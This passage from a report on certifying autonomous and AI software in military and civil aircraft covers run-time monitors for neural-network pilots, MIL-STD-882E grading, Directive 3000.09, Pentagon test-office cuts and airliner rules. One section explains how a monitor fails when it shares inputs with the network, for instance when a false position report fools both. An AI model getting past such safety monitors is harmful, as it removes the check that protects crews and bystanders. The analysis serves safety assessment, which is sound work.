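DO-178C relies on engineers being able to trace each piece of code to a requirement, but they can't trace a single weight in a neural network to any particular requirement. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, found that most standards of the time contained little or nothing about autonomy and uncertainty.

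Regulators have since begun to fill the gap. EASA published guidance on machine learning in 2021 and extended it in 2024. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the network on data it has not seen. The 2024 version covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them, but EASA left learning by trial and error, the method used to train the Have Leash network, for later. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning in aviation.

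Requirements for training data would help with the weapons network, because a reviewer could notice that the simulator contained no practice missiles. But the reviewer would have to realize that practice missiles matter, just as an analyst must when listing the variables for STPA.

Standards for monitors do not depend on what the network has learned. ASTM, another standards body, has published one, F3269, for run-time assurance in uncrewed aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues say its first version was based on switching to a backup, and the second made it possible to use filters.

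### Whether a monitor is enough

Leveson considers AI "unassurable". In 2019 she wrote that trustworthy AI was not possible then or in the foreseeable future, even with new methods of analysis and design. She was writing about nuclear command and control, where she wanted to prohibit AI and use simple hardware instead of software wherever possible. Her reasons, that engineers cannot test such systems exhaustively or anticipate everything they might do, also apply to other weapons. Neural networks have become far more capable since then, but that does not necessarily make them easier to check.

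Supporters of monitors accept much of this. Hobbs and colleagues argue that engineers can leave the network largely unverified and concentrate on the monitor, which is simpler because it does not have to perform the mission well. The monitor gets no harder to check as the network grows, and engineers do not have to restart verification when the network changes. They see this as a "near-term certification path". It would suit projects like the April 2026 tests, whose new AI pilots were ready in three months.

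They also say that a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the network. A rough formula shows why:

accidents per hour = unsafe commands per hour × chance that the monitor fails to stop one

If a network gives an unsafe command once every ten hours and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of them, an accident happens about once in 100,000 hours. To reduce that to one accident in a billion hours, the monitor could miss only one unsafe command in 100 million, which is about as hard to demonstrate as the reliability of the network itself. With a network that gave an unsafe command once in 10,000 hours, the monitor could miss one in 100,000 and still meet that target.

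The formula also assumes that the two go wrong independently. In the Have Leash design, the network, the filter and the envelope monitor all receive the same position reports. A false report could make the network turn toward the leader and make the filter allow the turn. The monitor needs at least one source of information that the network does not use, such as a separate radar.

Using a monitor to limit a network's commands works best when engineers can express the danger as a distance and a safe backup is always available. Monitors therefore suit limits on height above the ground, separation from other aircraft and distance from the edge of a test range. They can also enforce a ban on launching live missiles in place of practice ones, by comparing the pilot's command with the list of stores. Hostility is harder to check because no sensor measures it directly. A monitor can restrict a weapons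 network to a list of permitted targets, but if the network mistakes an airliner for a fighter and the monitor relies on the same identification, the monitor will allow the launch.

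## Approving a system that overrides commands

Before software that overrides commands enters service in a US weapon, acquisition officials must accept the remaining safety risk. For an airliner, a regulator must approve the design. Both rarely read the code and rely instead on evidence from engineers. How much evidence they ask for depends heavily on how the engineers classified the software at the start.

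### How the Pentagon grades software

The main system safety standard for US weapons is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, which developers must follow when their contract requires it. It was published in 2012, and GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists a version amended in September 2023 as current. In 2024 a working group identified 62 gaps in the standard, which may lead to a new edition.

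Engineers rate the risk from hardware by combining how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. For software, the standard replaces likelihood with the degree of control the software has. It does this because software's reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware", according to a passage quoted by LDRA, a maker of software testing tools.

An accident is *catastrophic* if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, and *critical* if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put three people in the hospital or cost at least $1 million. *Marginal* and *negligible* accidents are milder. The standard has five categories of control:

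- *Autonomous*: the software controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can intervene in time to prevent an accident.
- *Semi-autonomous*: the software controls dangerous hardware, but an independent safeguard has time to intervene.
- *Redundant fault tolerant*: the software issues a command that a person or another device must complete, and several independent safeguards exist.
- *Influential*: the software gives operators safety-related information, but they don't have to act on it to avoid an accident.
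- *No safety impact*: the software neither controls safety-significant hardware nor supplies safety-significant information.

Slides from a conference of NDIA, a defense industry association, show how severity and control combine into a *criticality index*, in which 1 is the most demanding:

| Control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
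| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the developer must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2, the developer can skip the code analysis, and at index 3, the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work.

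### Two grades for the missile rule

Suppose the engineers in the missile case thought of their rule as a convenience that spares the pilot the trouble of selecting again. The worst result they imagined was a launch from the less preferred side of the aircraft. They also reasoned that the pilot commands the launch and the software only chooses the station. Another team might start from the fact that the rule can send a release signal to a live missile:

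| | Convenience feature | Software able to release a live weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome considered | The pilot fires the less preferred missile | A friendly crew dies |
| Severity | Negligible | Catastrophic |
| Control | No safety impact | Autonomous |
| Criticality index | 5 | 1 |
| Safety work | None | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth tests |

The first grade misapplies the standard, because software that decides which launcher receives the release signal controls safety-significant hardware. But correcting the control category alone would only move the index to 4, since every kind of control gets a 4 when the severity is negligible.

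The pilot pulled the trigger for a different missile, so the pull was no check on the software's swap, and nobody could stop the launch once the software had made it. The software therefore does not qualify as redundant fault tolerant, even though nothing launches until the pilot pulls the trigger. That classification would give an index of 2, even with the severity rated catastrophic, and spare the developer the code analysis.

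The severity grade depends on whether somebody thought of a flight with both live and practice missiles. If nobody did, the rule gets a low-criticality index, and nobody is then required to look for such flights. Of the tasks required at index 1, the requirements analysis and a test with both kinds of missile on board are the most likely to expose the danger.

Labeling an override a "convenience feature" also affects how later changes are approved. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, effective September 8, 2026, that requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. AI-generated changes to a "convenience feature" would still go through code review but might not need that extra approval. The instruction also makes reusing existing software the default, so developers could reuse a station-selection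 rule on an aircraft with a different load.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

If a developer skips the work that the index calls for, the program has to record a risk: high for index 1, serious for 2, medium for 3 and low for 4. A Pentagon instruction separate from the standard names who may accept each risk, as Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 System Safety* notes. Traditionally, the service's top acquisition official accepts high risks, a program executive officer accepts serious ones, and the program manager accepts the rest. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace the program executive officers, and they will presumably accept serious risks instead.

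A representative of the weapon's users must also agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. A pilot reviewing the risk might well ask what happens on a ferry flight with a mixed load. If the system were labeled a convenience, there would be no risk to accept, so a pilot would not need to be consulted.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets further requirements for weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. The department issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned Hegseth in a letter that a hasty revision could endanger troops and allies, and asked how the department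 would offset any cut in testing or in human judgment over the use of force.

The update was due on September 3. It was still pending in late July, and no new text appears to have become public by early December. The latest public version is therefore the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a committee vote does not bind the department.

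Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing before a weapon enters service, including an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". When the software changes later, testers must check that critical safety features still work and identify any new operating states. The Pentagon's test office can order extra tests of each new state. This works well for a new mode, which is a new operating state, but a new rule for choosing a missile might not create a new state and so might not trigger the extra tests.

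An *unintended engagement* is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The launch in the missile case fits this definition, although every part of the system met its requirements. The directive's definition of failure is wider than Leveson's. It includes a system's inability to perform "as intended or designed", and it lists faulty interaction between human and machine among the causes. A developer therefore could not defend the launch by showing that the system met its specification. But the directive requires only that the level of unintended engagements be "acceptable", and it gives no number.

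Operators must be able to see which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. They also need clear feedback on its status and a way to turn its functions on and off. The services must train them in what the system can and cannot do. The missile system would have failed the training requirement and arguably the feedback requirement.

### A rule that picks the weapon while a human picks the target

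The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Most such systems need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. A *semi-autonomous* system is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may track targets, prioritize the selected ones or decide when to fire. The directive doesn't mention choosing which missile to fire, but its list of permitted functions is open-ended, and that choice seems to belong on it.

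The missile rule must therefore meet the requirements for testing, interfaces and training, but it does not need senior review. Lawfare notes that many people wrongly think the directive bans certain weapons, when it only determines which ones need senior review.

The exemption depends on what the designers intended. In the missile case, the pilot had chosen an aircraft only for a simulated shot, so the software engaged a target that no human had selected for attack. But a weapon intended to fire only at selected targets is still classified as semi-autonomous, even if it sometimes fires at others.

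A swap between missiles that have locked on to different aircraft comes closer to requiring senior review. If the designers knew this could happen and allowed it, the software would be choosing the target as well as the missile, and the case for review would be strong.

The ordered update could change which software gets reviewed. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and calls for tighter definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses a broader change, which is to treat the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would make it harder to leave selection software out of a review on the grounds that it sits between the target and the missile.

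### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an office that independently assesses whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The office had 94 staff at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses a different baseline of 126 authorized civilian positions. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025.

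Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The services also have their own test teams. The broader argument for the cuts is that troops are in danger while they wait for a weapon, so the department should accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in battle. Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that it was hardly efficient to gut the office that makes sure equipment is safe to use. Senator Jack Reed called the move "reckless and damaging".

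GAO published its audit on June 30, 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in one year, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programs had finished testing or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. It oversaw only 15 of about 110 fast-track acquisition programs. Its staff told GAO that they were handling more programs, often outside their expertise, and that the services could use fast tracks to avoid legally required tests. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a case of this happening.

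By August 2026 the office had also taken its reports off its public website. An official said adversaries could use AI to profile US weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That concern is reasonable, but it is weaker for reports that had been public for years and that others had presumably copied. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that publishing the reports helps get critical deficiencies fixed before they hurt anyone.

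Directive 3000.09 requires testing even for programs this office does not oversee, but the cuts make it less likely that someone outside a program will design or question its tests. That matters for a rule like the missile swap, because an outsider might load the aircraft the way a squadron does instead of testing only against the specification. GAO's figures on how many programs the office oversees can't show how many dangerous rules will get through because of the cuts.

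The department is also speeding up approvals of counter-drone weapons. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk under a memo described in *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's copy of the Pentagon's announcement. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials who refuse a request must give written reasons, but the announcement mentions no such requirement for approvals. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that in November Hegseth issued a corrected copy of what appears to be the same memo.

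Skipping a repeated review saves time and usually loses nothing, but material changes are hard to recognize. Hanging a practice round beside a live one changes no software and may look routine, yet it made the missile rule dangerous.

### The safety rule for airliners

For airliners, the central regulation is 14 CFR 25.1309, which the FAA rewrote in 2024. It generally applies to new designs, so aircraft already approved can keep to the older version. Manufacturers must sort *failure conditions* by their effect and show that the worse ones are rarer. The frequencies come from the FAA's guidance:

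| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin or a much heavier workload | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Once in a billion flight hours |

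In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

The 2024 version added limits on *latent* failures, which stay hidden until something else goes wrong. A dead monitor is an example, because nobody misses it until the controller it guards gives a bad command. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical. The chance that the hidden failure is present may be at most 1 in 1,000, and once it is present, the catastrophe may happen at most once in 100,000 hours. Meeting only those two limits would give

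1/1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/100,000,000 per hour

This is still ten times the overall limit of one in a billion, so the monitor or the controller has to fail less often than its own limit allows.

As with the missile rule, much depends on the first label, which for aircraft often depends on what the pilots will do. FAA guidance lets a manufacturer take credit for a correct response if pilots can make it in time and without exceptional skill or strength. The guidance describes calculating the probability of crew errors as infeasible, so in practice the analysis may treat an accepted response as certain.

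Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS on the 737 MAX as "major" in normal flight because it assumed pilots would counter it quickly. That rating allowed the software to depend on one sensor. If Boeing had rated it "catastrophic", as one of its test pilots did, the allowed frequency would have been 10,000 times lower, and the rules would have prohibited a design in which a single failed sensor could cause it. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that such assessments consider all the alerts and indications a crew would face at once. The 2024 regulation requires displays and controls to minimize crew errors. It also requires systems to inform the crew of unsafe conditions in time for them to act, but does not set a response time.

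The numerical limits also cover failure conditions, so they are hard to apply to an override that works as designed, as the A320's stall protection did in the gusts at Bilbao. Another paragraph of the regulation is more useful here because it requires systems to perform as intended in the conditions the aircraft will meet, but someone still has to anticipate conditions such as those gusts. Reports of derived requirements and the disclosures required since 2020 give assessors more rules to examine, but they don't list the situations in which to examine them.

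### Paperwork and direct evidence

A common objection to all these procedures is that they reward paperwork. A developer can complete every task for index 1 and produce hundreds of pages without learning what the software does on a ferry flight. The tasks measure effort, and developers have a reason to choose a low grade because each step down saves them work.

The usual defense of basing approval on documents is that direct evidence about the rarest failures cannot be obtained. Unlike tests, documents also record who decided what, so an outsider can question a decision years later.

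That defense is sound for a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but most questions about override rules are easier to test. Unannounced simulator runs can show how quickly pilots respond. A single ground test with a practice missile on one side and a simulated live one on the other can show which station receives the release signal. When such a test takes a day or two, a written argument that the answer is obvious should not replace it. The objection applies to an approval process to the extent that it accepts the written argument instead.

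Records alone are also weak after a system enters service. Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring for changes that could cause failures. In October 2026 GAO reported on ten Pentagon AI projects, and officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, out of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, but an official who approves a weapon should know whether anyone will continuously monitor it.

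### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can ask the same questions about a missile rule, a stall protection system or a neural network. The last column lists evidence that developers may offer but that does not answer the question.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| What is the worst thing the rule can do? | A hazard analysis that traces the output to the weapon or control surface | The name or purpose of the feature |
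| In which situations does it do more harm than good? | Separate estimates for combat, training and ferry flights | An average success rate |
| What does it do in every combination of conditions? | A complete decision table, checked against the hazard analysis | Full code coverage |
| What else could produce the readings that trigger it? | Tests with frozen, wrong and conflicting sensors | Agreement among identical sensors |
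| Who knows about it? | Interviews with ordinary crews, trainers and mission planners | A paragraph in the manual |
| What will a surprised crew do? | Timed simulator runs without warning | The designers' estimate of the response time |
| Can the operator stop it in time? | A demonstration from the operator's seat, with the other alarms sounding | The existence of a switch |
| What has changed since the last approval? | A comparison of software, loads and uses, with new tests where they differ | A clean service record |
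| Who will notice if it acts wrongly in service? | A named office that receives a record of each activation | A general promise to monitor |

The reviewer should choose some of the test cases personally, because a developer who has overlooked a situation will also leave it out of the tests. It also helps to ask the developers for a case in which the rule did the wrong thing, since a team that has never found one may not have looked hard.

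A reviewer can approve a weapon with limits while a question remains unanswered. The reviewer could approve the missile system with swapping turned off, or only for flights without practice rounds, until the developer has tested a mixed load. Turning the rule off in software is safer, because a restriction on loading works only if the ground crew knows about it.
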